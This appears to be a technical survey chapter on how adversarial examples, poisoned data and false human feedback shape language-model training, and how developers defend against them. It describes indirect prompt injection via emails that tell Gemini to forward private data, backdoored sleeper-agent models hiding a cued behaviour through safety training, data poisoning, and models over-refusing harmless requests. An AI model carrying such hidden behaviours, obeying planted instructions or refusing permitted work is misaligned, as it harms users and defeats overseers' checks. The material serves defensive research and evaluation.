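Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT made it more robust to attacks, including attacks from a different project. On Bartolo and colleagues' sets, it scored 6 to 10 points higher than with ordinary training. But it did worse on ordinary questions about similar passages and on 11 of the 12 outside datasets, which included questions about news stories, biology and school textbooks.

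DROP, whose questions were also written by people trying to fool a model, was the exception among the outside datasets. Training on the successful attacks did almost 10 points better there than ordinary training. So the gain carried over to other attackers and passages, but only when someone had written the questions to be hard for a model.

The results for the other models were similar but less consistent. BERT did significantly worse on 9 of the 12 outside datasets after training on attacks that had fooled it. ELECTRA did no better on the earlier adversarial sets after training on attacks against it than after ordinary training.

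The losses may be due to the kinds of questions workers asked. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about something else. A model trained on their questions then gets less practice with dates and names, which ordinary people often ask about.

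### Successful attacks and mere attempts

The middle column of the table may hold the experiment's most useful result. Training on questions that workers wrote to fool BERT, whether or not the questions succeeded, protected against attacks about as well as training on the successful ones alone. It also lowered scores on the outside datasets much less, by an average of 1.3 points instead of 5.9.

Researchers usually keep only the successful attacks. This removes every example the model already handles well, which may explain part of the loss in performance. It probably also raises the share of wrong labels, because a question with a wrong recorded answer counts as a successful attack when the model answers correctly.

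Suppose workers write 1,000 questions and record the wrong answer for 40 of them. The model answers those 40 correctly, so they all count as successes for the workers. Of the other 960 questions, the model misses a quarter, or 240. A developer who keeps only the successes has 280 questions, and 14% of them have wrong recorded answers, compared with 4% of the original 1,000.

Bartolo and colleagues' figures fit this account. For 12% of the test and validation questions that fooled BiDAF, and 17% of those that fooled RoBERTa, none of three other people gave an answer that matched the writer's. Some of these questions were valid but difficult, so the share of false labels was probably lower. The researchers removed the doubtful questions from the tests but did not run the same check on the training sets.

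Kaushik and colleagues also added each of their sets to 23,100 existing questions. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the outside datasets when trained on the existing questions alone. Adding ordinary questions raised this to 47.7%, and adding the random selection of attempts raised it to 47.0%. Adding only the successful attacks lowered it to 42.2%, even though the model had 50% more training data.

The successful attacks did almost no harm on new questions from the same source as the existing data, where the score fell only from 73.5% to 72.6%. A developer who tested the model only on such questions would think that the existing data had protected it, although it had lost more than four points elsewhere. Bartolo and colleagues' reassuring result with SQuAD came from this easier kind of test. They also used almost nine ordinary questions for each attack, while Kaushik and colleagues used about two.

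### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of attacks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of further rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Running rounds for years was impractical, so they limited the task to ten paragraphs, on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements that followed from a paragraph or did not.

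Researchers compared three methods of collecting statements over 20 rounds. One group of workers wrote without a model, another attacked a fixed model, and a third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each method produced 11,000 statements, of which around 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

For the test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote about 1,000 new statements on the same ten paragraphs. They tried to cover many kinds of reasoning and did not have a model to fool.

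Training on ordinary data produced the more accurate model for the first four rounds, or about 2,200 statements per method. That advantage then disappeared, because the model's accuracy stopped rising while training on attacks continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against an updated opponent was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. People were right 93.2% of the time.

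Attacks against the updated model cost about twice as much per example, since workers took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value in the long run, when ordinary workers were adding little that was new. The attackers' statements were more varied and longer, averaging 12 words instead of 10, and a model that saw only the statement and not the paragraph was less accurate at guessing the answer.

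About half of the advantage carried over to a different model. After training on all 20 rounds, ALBERT scored 85.8% with the dynamic attacks and 83.1% with ordinary data, a gap of 2.7 points. The gap was about 5.5 points for RoBERTa, the model the workers had attacked.

### How both results can be right

Kaushik and colleagues found that attacks made models worse on ordinary questions, while the smaller study found that they made a model better on questions nobody had written to fool it. The number of rounds explains part of this apparent conflict. In the smaller study, ordinary data was also ahead at first, so stopping after one round would have led to a conclusion like that of Kaushik and colleagues.

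The number of examples cannot be the explanation, because Kaushik and colleagues collected more training questions in a single round than Wallace and colleagues collected verified statements in all 20. But Kaushik and colleagues spread their questions over about 3,400 passages, with only three or four for each, while Wallace and colleagues had nearly 700 statements for each paragraph.

Attackers who make so many attempts at one paragraph eventually cover most of what someone could reasonably say about it. After workers have used up the obvious facts about Faraday's career, they ask how many aunts and uncles he must have had. The experts' test used the same paragraphs, so this coverage raised the model's score. The test could not show whether the model had become better at reading new paragraphs.

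Data from attacks on the updated model gave significantly better results than data from attacks on the fixed one. But on familiar paragraphs, even the data from attacks on the fixed model ended up giving better results than the ordinary workers' data.

The strongest reason to think the test matters most comes from Wallace and colleagues themselves, who tried their final models on two outside datasets. One of these detects models that judge a statement by its word overlap with the passage. All three final models did about as well as each other and the model they had started from, so twenty rounds of attack had given no visible benefit on new material.

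They did no visible harm there either, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found losses. The starting model had already been trained on several large sets of ordinary examples, and 7,000 new ones may have been too few to change its general behavior. The two studies also used different tasks. To test the remaining disagreement directly, researchers could run 20 rounds on thousands of passages and then measure accuracy on passages from elsewhere.

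Wallace and colleagues' result may be more relevant for a system with a narrow, stable job. A chatbot that answers questions about one company's returns policy resembles a model that only has to read ten paragraphs, because attackers can cover most of what customers might ask. A general assistant is more like a model that must read any passage, so its robustness on familiar material is a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

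### Attackers who adapt to current models

Recent work on large language models has focused on the second rung, especially on attackers who change their methods after the developer has trained the model. Most of these attackers are programs, so the work provides only indirect evidence about what can be learned from human attacks.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models. In one scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise her email, and an attacker has sent her a message with hidden instructions to forward private information. The attacker doesn't know what information she has or exactly what she will ask, so the message has to work across different emails and requests. An attacking program refines the message on invented emails and requests, and the researchers then measure how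 often it works on others.

They found that many defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed when the attacks changed slightly. A fixed set is easy to replay and makes results comparable across versions of a model, but real attackers are not limited to it. In their work on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained on a limited collection of attacks can quickly overfit to them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

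Shi and colleagues recommend training on attacks. In their experience, when done carefully, it made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. They claim only better resistance to known attacks, because nobody can list every possible attack. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, since they follow the attacker's instructions too. A more capable model may therefore resist attacks less well than the one it replaces.

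The standard formula for adversarial training, which Lechner and colleagues applied to robots, helps to explain such failures. It minimises the loss under the most damaging small change μ to each input, averaged over the training set. Robustness in use depends on the same average taken over all the prompts that people might write. A stronger search for μ gives better protection close to each training prompt, but none for prompts that are far from all of them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this explains why a model may refuse a request wrapped in an elaborate computer-generated attack, but comply when someone translates the plain request into another language or puts it in the past tense.

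Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that exploit one model's quirks from natural prompts, which tend to work on many models because those models learned from much of the same data. This resembles the difference between questions that a retrained copy of BERT could answer and questions that stayed difficult. To find more natural prompts, they had a language model write 1,000 prompts that might lead to each harmful answer, and trained on the 16 most effective. They report much better robustness than with earlier methods on two small open models. A developer might use a similar method to broaden a collection of human attacks.

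The variety of the attacks appears to matter as well as their number. *CHASE* (2026) compared two models whose training differed only in the source of the attacks. The first trained on attacks from a method that repeatedly refines a prompt, and the second on attacks from a program that had learned to attack through reinforcement learning. The first model became much more resistant to the refinement method, and would have looked well protected if tested only on that method, but it did poorly against attacks that worked differently. Averaged over all the methods, attack success fell by 28.6% for the first model and 43.2% for the second.

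### Before and after release

Release changes the test in several ways, one of which is that the system faces far more attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Testers who make 200 tries before release have an 82% chance of seeing no success. If users make 100,000 tries in the first month, they will succeed about 100 times.

Attackers can also share what works. Shi and colleagues pay most attention to attacks that are easy to build and can be used against many people, because a single discovery could affect all of them. A low success rate across many attacks is little reassurance if one of them works every time and anyone can copy it.

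Other differences make a model look more vulnerable in the laboratory than it is in use. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini without the additional safeguards in Google's products, such as those in the application that runs it. An attack that fools the model may still fail against the whole system. An attack's success rate in the laboratory can therefore be higher or lower than in real use, and a developer can't correct for the difference without testing the complete product.

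Ordinary use can also reveal problems that attackers had no reason to look for, such as the way OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered users. The attackers in most of the experiments above wanted a wrong or forbidden answer, so OpenAI would not have learned from such attacks that the update was too agreeable.

Comparing a model before and after release requires a common measure. Suppose users report 20 successful attacks in the first month, when the system handles a million conversations, and 60 in the sixth month, when it handles ten million. Reports have tripled, but the rate per conversation has fallen by 70%. The lower rate might still reflect users who have stopped reporting rather than a safer model. A developer can check by having people label a random sample of conversations, but labeling enough of them to catch rare attacks may be expensive.

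Google DeepMind continuously runs its attacking programs against past, current and new versions of Gemini. This shows whether a new version resists the same amount of effort better than the old one. User reports cannot show this because users' effort and methods keep changing. Developers still need live data to find out what people send. If attacks in use start to differ from those in the laboratory, the developer can give the new ones to the testers and repeat the comparison.

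## What adversarial and malicious feedback can damage

Retraining on new attacks can also make a system worse. Even when every label is correct, the training may make a model refuse harmless requests, or may hide a fault instead of removing it. False labels and ratings train the model to give wrong answers. In several of these cases, the developer's usual test scores stay the same or improve, so detecting the damage requires a test designed to look for it.

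### Refusing harmless requests

Attackers disguise harmful requests. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison may ask for them as part of a novel, a school project or a translation exercise. A developer who trains a model on these requests wants it to detect the request for poison instructions, but it may learn to detect the fictional framing instead.

Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, and the words "for my novel" appear in 300 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless requests. About 97% of the requests with those words are attacks, so a model that refuses them all makes few mistakes on this data. In use, attacks are much rarer. If they make up 100 of every 100,000 requests, and the words appear at the same rates as in training, the model would refuse 30 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 3% of the requests it refuses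 for those words would be attacks.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as another example of a question that leads to such over-refusal. It is a routine question about stopping a computer program, but it resembles one about killing a snake.

Developers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that contain alarming words. XSTest pairs such requests with similar harmful ones, and OR-Bench collects harmless requests that look unsafe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open-weight models on these two tests and two others, and had language models judge the replies. The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench.

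| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving harmful replies to harmful ones (r = −0.03), so a high refusal rate is no evidence that a model is safe. Airavata refused four in ten harmless requests and still gave harmful replies to more than one in ten harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both measures.

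This correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that a developer can make one model stricter without making it refuse more harmless requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models over-refuse noticeably after safety training. R2D, an existing method tested in the paper, refused harmful requests at a high rate but often refused many more harmless ones as well.

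The newest models in the audit date from early 2025, and all have public weights, so their scores are a poor guide to the latest commercial systems. Scores also depend on the test. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but only 4.22% of those in XSTest. Refusals can also be concentrated in prompts about particular groups, which an average doesn't show. On a test about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B refused on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

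The obvious remedy is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the developer in the example adds 300 harmless requests from novelists, only 49% of the training requests that mention a novel are harmful. The phrase then no longer helps the model identify harmful requests, so the model has to use the rest of the request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes a further training step, called contrastive refinement, to help models tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

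*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced XSB, a successor to XSTest with 340 harmless prompts and 240 harmful ones, and a companion set that tests whole conversations. For some types of prompt in XSB, the designers made the harmful version by removing or changing the detail that made the original safe. Developers can write such training pairs in the same way, as long as they keep the test prompts out of training.

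A developer with this problem would see attacks succeed less often after each round, which looks like progress, while users complain or rephrase ordinary questions. The developer can detect the change by testing the same look-alikes before and after each round and reporting refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* also combines the two rates into one F1 score, but a single score can't show which rate changed. The paper's 500 harmless requests came from a general set of instructions, and few ordinary instructions look dangerous enough to cause a mistaken refusal.

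### Strained attacks and wrong labels

As a model improves, attackers have to work harder to fool it, and their examples can become less natural. A tester might get a scam past a spam filter by removing the link, the request for money and the company name. The message could then hardly cheat anyone, but it still enters the training set as spam, and the filter may learn to block short, vague emails such as "Are you free later?"

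The developer would see false alarms on a kind of message that real scammers seldom send. To check for this, the developer can mix the tester's messages with real scams and ask someone who has seen neither to tell them apart. If that person can do so easily, the tester's messages are a poor sample of real scams. Counting features, such as length or the first word of a question, checks the same thing with less effort.

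Wrong labels also make up a growing share of the successful attacks. In the earlier example, workers recorded a wrong answer for 40 of 1,000 questions, and all 40 counted as successes because the model answered them correctly. The table shows what happens if workers make 40 mistakes in every round while the model improves.

| Share of the other 960 questions that the model misses | Genuine successes | Share of all successes with a wrong label |
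|---|---|---|
| 25% | 240 | 14% |
| 5% | 48 | 45% |
| 1% | about 10 | about 80% |

The workers make mistakes as often in the last row as in the first, but they rarely succeed, so mistakes make up a larger share of their submissions. In practice, they may also make more mistakes, because people who struggle to find a clear failure are tempted to submit a doubtful one.

In this example the attackers' success rate cannot fall below 4%, however good the model becomes. A developer who saw the rate level off might order more rounds, although most of the new training data would now be wrong. To find the cause, the developer can have people who cannot see the writers' answers relabel a sample of successful attacks from each round. If their disagreement with the writers grows, more of the remaining "failures" are labelling errors rather than model errors.

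### Hiding a planted behaviour

Attack data can also conceal a fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave harmfully only when the prompt contained a certain cue. They then trained the models on attacks that drew out the harmful behaviour without the cue. This did not reliably remove the behaviour and could instead teach a model to recognise the real cue more exactly. Such a model passes its tests but still misbehaves when the cue appears.

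Training on adversarial examples can leave a failure in place because the examples cover only the failures that someone has found. Suppose an office assistant forwards private files whenever a message contains a certain project code. Testers don't know the code, but they find a few similar ones that also work, and the developer trains the assistant to refuse when it sees those. Two rules now fit all the training data: "never forward the files" and "forward them only for the exact code". Nothing in the data favours the first rule, and the second may need a smaller change to the model.

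Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, have since studied planted behaviour in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When they contaminated only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from example replies, later training on honest preference comparisons almost eliminated the planted behaviour. When they also contaminated the comparisons, it came back. In training with a separate reward model, neither contaminated dataset had much effect by itself, but together they produced the behaviour.

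Sanderson and colleagues conclude that honest preference training deactivates a planted behaviour without eliminating it. They found that the behaviour stayed almost absent as long as the later data was clean. Their work shows that a developer who checks each dataset's effect separately can underestimate the danger of the datasets combined. They did not test training on attacks, so their result doesn't confirm the earlier finding about such training.

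A developer with such a model would see nothing wrong, because ordinary tests are very unlikely to contain the cue. The researchers could measure the behaviour only because they had planted it themselves. Developers can likewise plant a harmless behaviour with a known cue in a copy of the model, such as ending every reply with the same word, then run the whole training process and check whether the behaviour survives. This shows whether the process removes planted behaviour in general. It cannot find planted behaviour they don't know about, so developers still need to know who supplied the data for every stage.

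### Chatbots that learn from the public

Members of the public may give false feedback as soon as a system starts to learn from them. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Some of these posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so Tay is better evidence of how some people treat a public chatbot than of how false labels affect training.

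Ju and colleagues studied the effect on training directly. They built a benchmark, SafetyMix, from messages whose true labels they knew, and gave each simulated user about ten of them. They then trained a small classifier on these users' labels to separate safe messages from harmful ones, with only 200 messages in each training set. Half the users were helpers, who sent ordinary messages and labelled them correctly. The other half were trolls of one of six types.

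| Type of troll | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Difficult | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "harmful" |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and harmful only | Always "safe" |

The difficult messages came from people who had tried to fool a classifier. A harmful one might contain no offensive words but still be cruel to anyone who understands it.

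When all the users were helpers, the trained classifier had an error rate of 4% on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, with errors on safe and harmful messages weighted equally. When half the users were ordinary trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels, about 40% of all labels were false and the error rate rose to 31%.

### Filtering messages or filtering people

Ju and colleagues tried several ways of cleaning the data. Most start by dividing the training messages into parts, training a classifier on all but one part, and using it to predict the labels in the part left out. The researchers repeat this for every part, so each message gets a prediction from a classifier that has not seen its label. If the prediction differs from the user's label, the label may be false.

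A per-example filter removes a message or reverses its label when the label disagrees with the prediction. A per-user filter calculates how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions and discards all messages from users whose rate exceeds a limit. The combined filter first discards all messages from the users with the highest rates, then removes suspicious messages from everyone else.

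A softer method gives each message x a score:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g(the same user's other messages)

f(x) = y · p + (1 − y) · (1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the user marked the message harmful and 0 if safe, and p is the predicted probability that it is harmful. So f is the probability the classifier gives to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The weight α sets how much the message counts compared with its sender's record. The filter removes messages whose score falls below a cut-off.

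Suppose a user marks a sarcastic message as safe, and the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being harmful, so f is 0.4. With α = 0.5, the score is 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 if they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps the message in the first case and removes it in the second, although the message and its label are the same.

The table gives the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering. The last column gives the error rate that would result from a perfect filter, which removes all the false labels and no others.

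| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined | Soft score | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
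| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter was the best or joint best against five of the six types. People who give one false label tend to give more, so a user's record helps settle doubtful cases. But most trolls also give some true labels, and the per-user filter throws these away.

When there were only helpers and no trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it wrongly removed some honest labels. Against ordinary trolls, it removed 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false.

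### Why harmful messages marked "safe" defeat the filters

Gaslight trolls made every filter that relied on disagreement worse than no filter. The combined filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

These filters rely on the classifier being right more often than the trolls. But the classifier learns from the same data, in which all the difficult harmful messages come from trolls, who label them "safe". A classifier trained on some of these messages therefore learns to label the others "safe" too. Its labels match the trolls' labels, so the filters let them through.

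The same classifier may then disagree with the helpers. Only helpers mark messages harmful, so a filter that discards some of their labels removes part of the only evidence of what harmful text looks like. The per-example filter found 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were true. In a set of 200 messages with 100 false labels, it would remove about 12 false labels and 29 true ones.

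The loss of true labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the per-user filter removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and nothing else, yet had the highest error rate, 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that difficult messages and one-sided labels are especially damaging together. Another possible factor is that the decision to stop training depended on a separate set of only 24 messages, which could also contain trolls' labels.

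A developer would see the filter removing suspicious data as intended and the classifier agreeing well with the data that remains. Only a test set labelled by trusted people reveals the damage, and it should include difficult messages. The 1,000 test messages in this study were ordinary, so the trolls may have done even more harm to the classifier's judgement of the difficult messages they had mislabelled. Developers could also add difficult harmful messages with true labels to the training data. Paid attackers produce such messages, though Ju and colleagues did not test this remedy.

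The percentages may not apply to larger systems. Trolls rarely make up half of a public service's users, 200 messages is a tiny training set, and real trolls may not behave like any of the six types. The study also covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether errors would accumulate or shrink as a system kept learning.

User-level filters can also exclude honest people with unusual views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined a set of harmfulness ratings in which some raters were much less consistent than others. The more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and raters' backgrounds explained almost none of the inconsistency. Before using such a filter, a developer should count how many verdicts it changes and have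 trusted people review some of them.

### What people sent to BlenderBot 3

If a chatbot treats every unflagged message as acceptable, its rudest users have the same effect as gaslight trolls even when nobody explicitly labels their messages safe, so the case is less artificial than it may seem.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta put on a public website for adults in the United States. Meta planned to improve it in batches with data from these conversations, because paid workers' messages might not reflect what ordinary users want. The researchers expected some users to be hostile and cited Tay as a precedent.

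In the conversations that Ju and colleagues examined, crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality. Of these, 42% were rude or inappropriate (about 13% of all human messages). Most of the rest were off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, so bored or confused people were probably the larger problem.

To test their filters on this data, the researchers had three workers judge each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. The soft score, which takes account of a user's other messages, identified poor messages more accurately than a score based on each message alone. This confirms that a person's record helps to identify bad messages, but because the users had not labelled anything, it doesn't show that filtering would have improved BlenderBot 3. A developer can repeat this check on any public system by having people judge a random sample of messages before the system learns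 from them.

### False votes on language models

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what one ordinary user could do to models with 7 billion parameters by voting falsely on their replies. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 votes were false. When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training.

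The effect was much weaker in open-ended answers, where the false facts mostly did not appear. Even when half of 10,000 votes were false, the model gave the false claim in only 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, and the promoted flaw appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it knows.

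The results also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, the false statements appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

Adding honest votes gave little protection. With 100 false votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose a false piece of financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no false votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the false votes all push the model the same way on one subject, and honest votes about other subjects don't counteract them. A developer should therefore check how many votes each narrow subject received and who cast them, as well as the overall share of votes that might be false.

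General test scores stayed about the same in these experiments, so a developer would need a better test to detect the damage. The developer can compare the model's answers before and after an update on the subjects that received the most votes, using both open and multiple-choice questions. If an answer has changed, the developer can train a copy without the votes of the accounts most active on that subject and see whether the old answer returns. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the open models they used lacked.

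### Defences against false comparisons

One defence limits how much any single comparison can change the scores. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction δ for each comparison to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + δ))

A penalty with weight λ keeps most of the corrections at zero. Suppose A is labelled better than B but currently scores 3 points lower. In ordinary training, this label pushes the two scores towards matching it, with a strength of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the best correction is δ = 3, which accounts for the label without changing the scores and reduces its push to 0.5. A comparison that already agrees with the scores needs no correction and keeps its usual influence.

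This method gave better results than standard DPO on dialogue and summarisation with Llama-2 7B, according to an AI judge. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if false labels make up a shrinking share of the data as the dataset grows, which rules out a group that always supplies 1% of the comparisons. If most labels on one subject are false, the scores will come to agree with them, and the method will treat the true labels as the surprising ones.

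Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, take a different approach. In a simplified language model, they can calculate before training how much it would matter if each label were false:

s = β · (distance between the descriptions of the two replies)

The description of a reply is a list of numbers that represents its content, and β is a setting in DPO. A pair of nearly identical replies has a small s, because swapping their labels hardly changes training. The defence removes the K comparisons with the largest s, without trying to identify the false labels. K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects.

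Yang and colleagues tested trimming on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the resulting model was from one trained on true labels. When the false labels were concentrated on the highest-impact comparisons, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack targeted a particular behaviour, trimming reduced it only from 0.130 to 0.118. In that comparison, the models trained with and without trimming were also penalised for moving far from their starting point.

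The defence also discards some correctly labelled comparisons, often between very different replies. When relatively few labels are false, losing this data can do more damage than the attack. Before adopting the defence, a developer can apply it to trusted data and measure the damage, then reverse a known number of labels and test whether the defence prevents more damage than it causes.

Early false answers can also cause a system that requests comparisons while it learns to stop trying the better option. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues propose a defence that raises the estimated value of the options so that the learner keeps exploring. This defence too is guaranteed to work only if the number of comparisons the attacker can falsify is limited. A developer can't know that number in advance, so these methods are safer as a supplement to checking who gave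 the feedback.

*SAFER* (2025) suggests examining the reward model itself. The method identifies internal features that affect the model's safety judgements and uses them to find the comparisons that deserve a closer look. Reviewers could then check those comparisons instead of the whole dataset.

### False praise from honest users

None of these defences would catch mistaken feedback from a customer who thanks a chatbot for a refund it never arranged. She has no record of trolling and means what she says, but she can't see that the chatbot didn't arrange the refund.

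In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how such reactions affect a system that keeps learning. Small language models worked on 30 tasks a day and each night trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. In one test, simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether the chatbot had carried out their request. The judge, a separate model, read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the chatbot.

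In a shopping test, users could see what the system had bought, but some were polite about failures. One version of the judge misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of the five systems that learned from it collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five systems that learned from this version stayed close to the performance of systems trained on true outcomes. They then declined slowly because the judge accepted few attempts, and by day 60 they were no better than systems that judged their own work.

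Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping test, a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts strongly predicted worse final performance (rank correlation −0.81). The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so larger systems may cope better. Any developer of a live system can measure this share by checking a random sample of customers logged as satisfied against the refund records to see how many received their money.

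## Choosing a mixture for a given system

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on helpers and how much on attackers. The right mixture depends on who will use the system and how bad each kind of failure would be. Estimates of both are usually rough, but a short calculation shows how wrong they would have to be to change the decision.

### Who will use the system, and what failures cost

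A hypothetical parcel company is about to release a customer-service chatbot. Most users will ask where their parcels are, but a few will try to make it reveal a stranger's address or approve a fraudulent refund.

To estimate how common these attacks will be, the company can have reviewers label a random sample of messages to its existing help desk. If 20 of 1,000 messages are hostile, the best estimate is 2%, and the true share is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Some people enjoy testing chatbots, so the chatbot may attract more attackers than the help desk did. The company should therefore consider higher figures too.

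Reviewers should count unusual but innocent messages separately. A customer who pastes in a customs form in Portuguese isn't hostile, but the chatbot may fail her as often as it fails to stop an attacker. Helpers can supply examples like hers without attacking the chatbot.

Next, the company estimates the cost of each kind of failure. If the chatbot misunderstands an ordinary question, the customer phones instead, which might cost $5. Refusing a harmless question has the same result, so over-refusal counts as an ordinary failure. A successful attack might cost $50 on average, because most produce only an embarrassing screenshot but a few lead to a false refund or a leaked address. An average can hide a rare disaster, so the company may do better to make the worst outcomes impossible, for example by giving the chatbot no access to addresses.

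### The break-even point

The company has trained two versions of the chatbot. System B's training included more attacks than System A's.

| | Fails on ordinary messages | Fails on hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 40% |
| System B | 6% | 15% |

Let h be the share of messages that are hostile, and let k be the cost of a hostile failure divided by the cost of an ordinary one. The average cost per message, counted in ordinary failures, is

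A: 0.04(1 − h) + 0.40kh

B: 0.06(1 − h) + 0.15kh

B is cheaper when the hostile failures it prevents outweigh the ordinary failures it adds:

0.25kh > 0.02(1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h > 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.25k)

If both kinds of failure are equally bad (k = 1), B is better when more than 7.4% of messages are hostile. If a hostile failure is ten times as bad (k = 10), B is better when more than about 0.8% are hostile.

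If 2% of messages are hostile, A would fail on 3,920 ordinary and 800 hostile messages in every 100,000, and B would fail on 5,880 and 300. A is better if all failures cost the same. At the company's prices, a hostile failure costs as much as ten ordinary ones, so A's failures cost as much as 11,920 ordinary failures and B's as much as 8,880, which makes B better. B remains better at these prices as long as more than about 0.8% of messages are hostile. The sample's whole range for that share, 1.3% to 3.1%, is above this threshold, so labelling more messages would be unlikely to change the choice.

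The formula treats every message separately, but a persistent attacker may need only one success. If each try had an independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 99% of the time against A and 80% against B. B's advantage would shrink from 25 points on a single try to 19 after ten tries and 4 after 20. If the damage happens once per attacker, the company should compare success rates per attacker instead of per message.

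### When the 15% does not carry over

B's 15% attack success rate may come from tests by the same people whose attacks helped train B. Real attackers could succeed more often, which would raise the break-even point.

| B's failure rate against real attackers | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
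| 35% | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| 40% | B is never better | B is never better |

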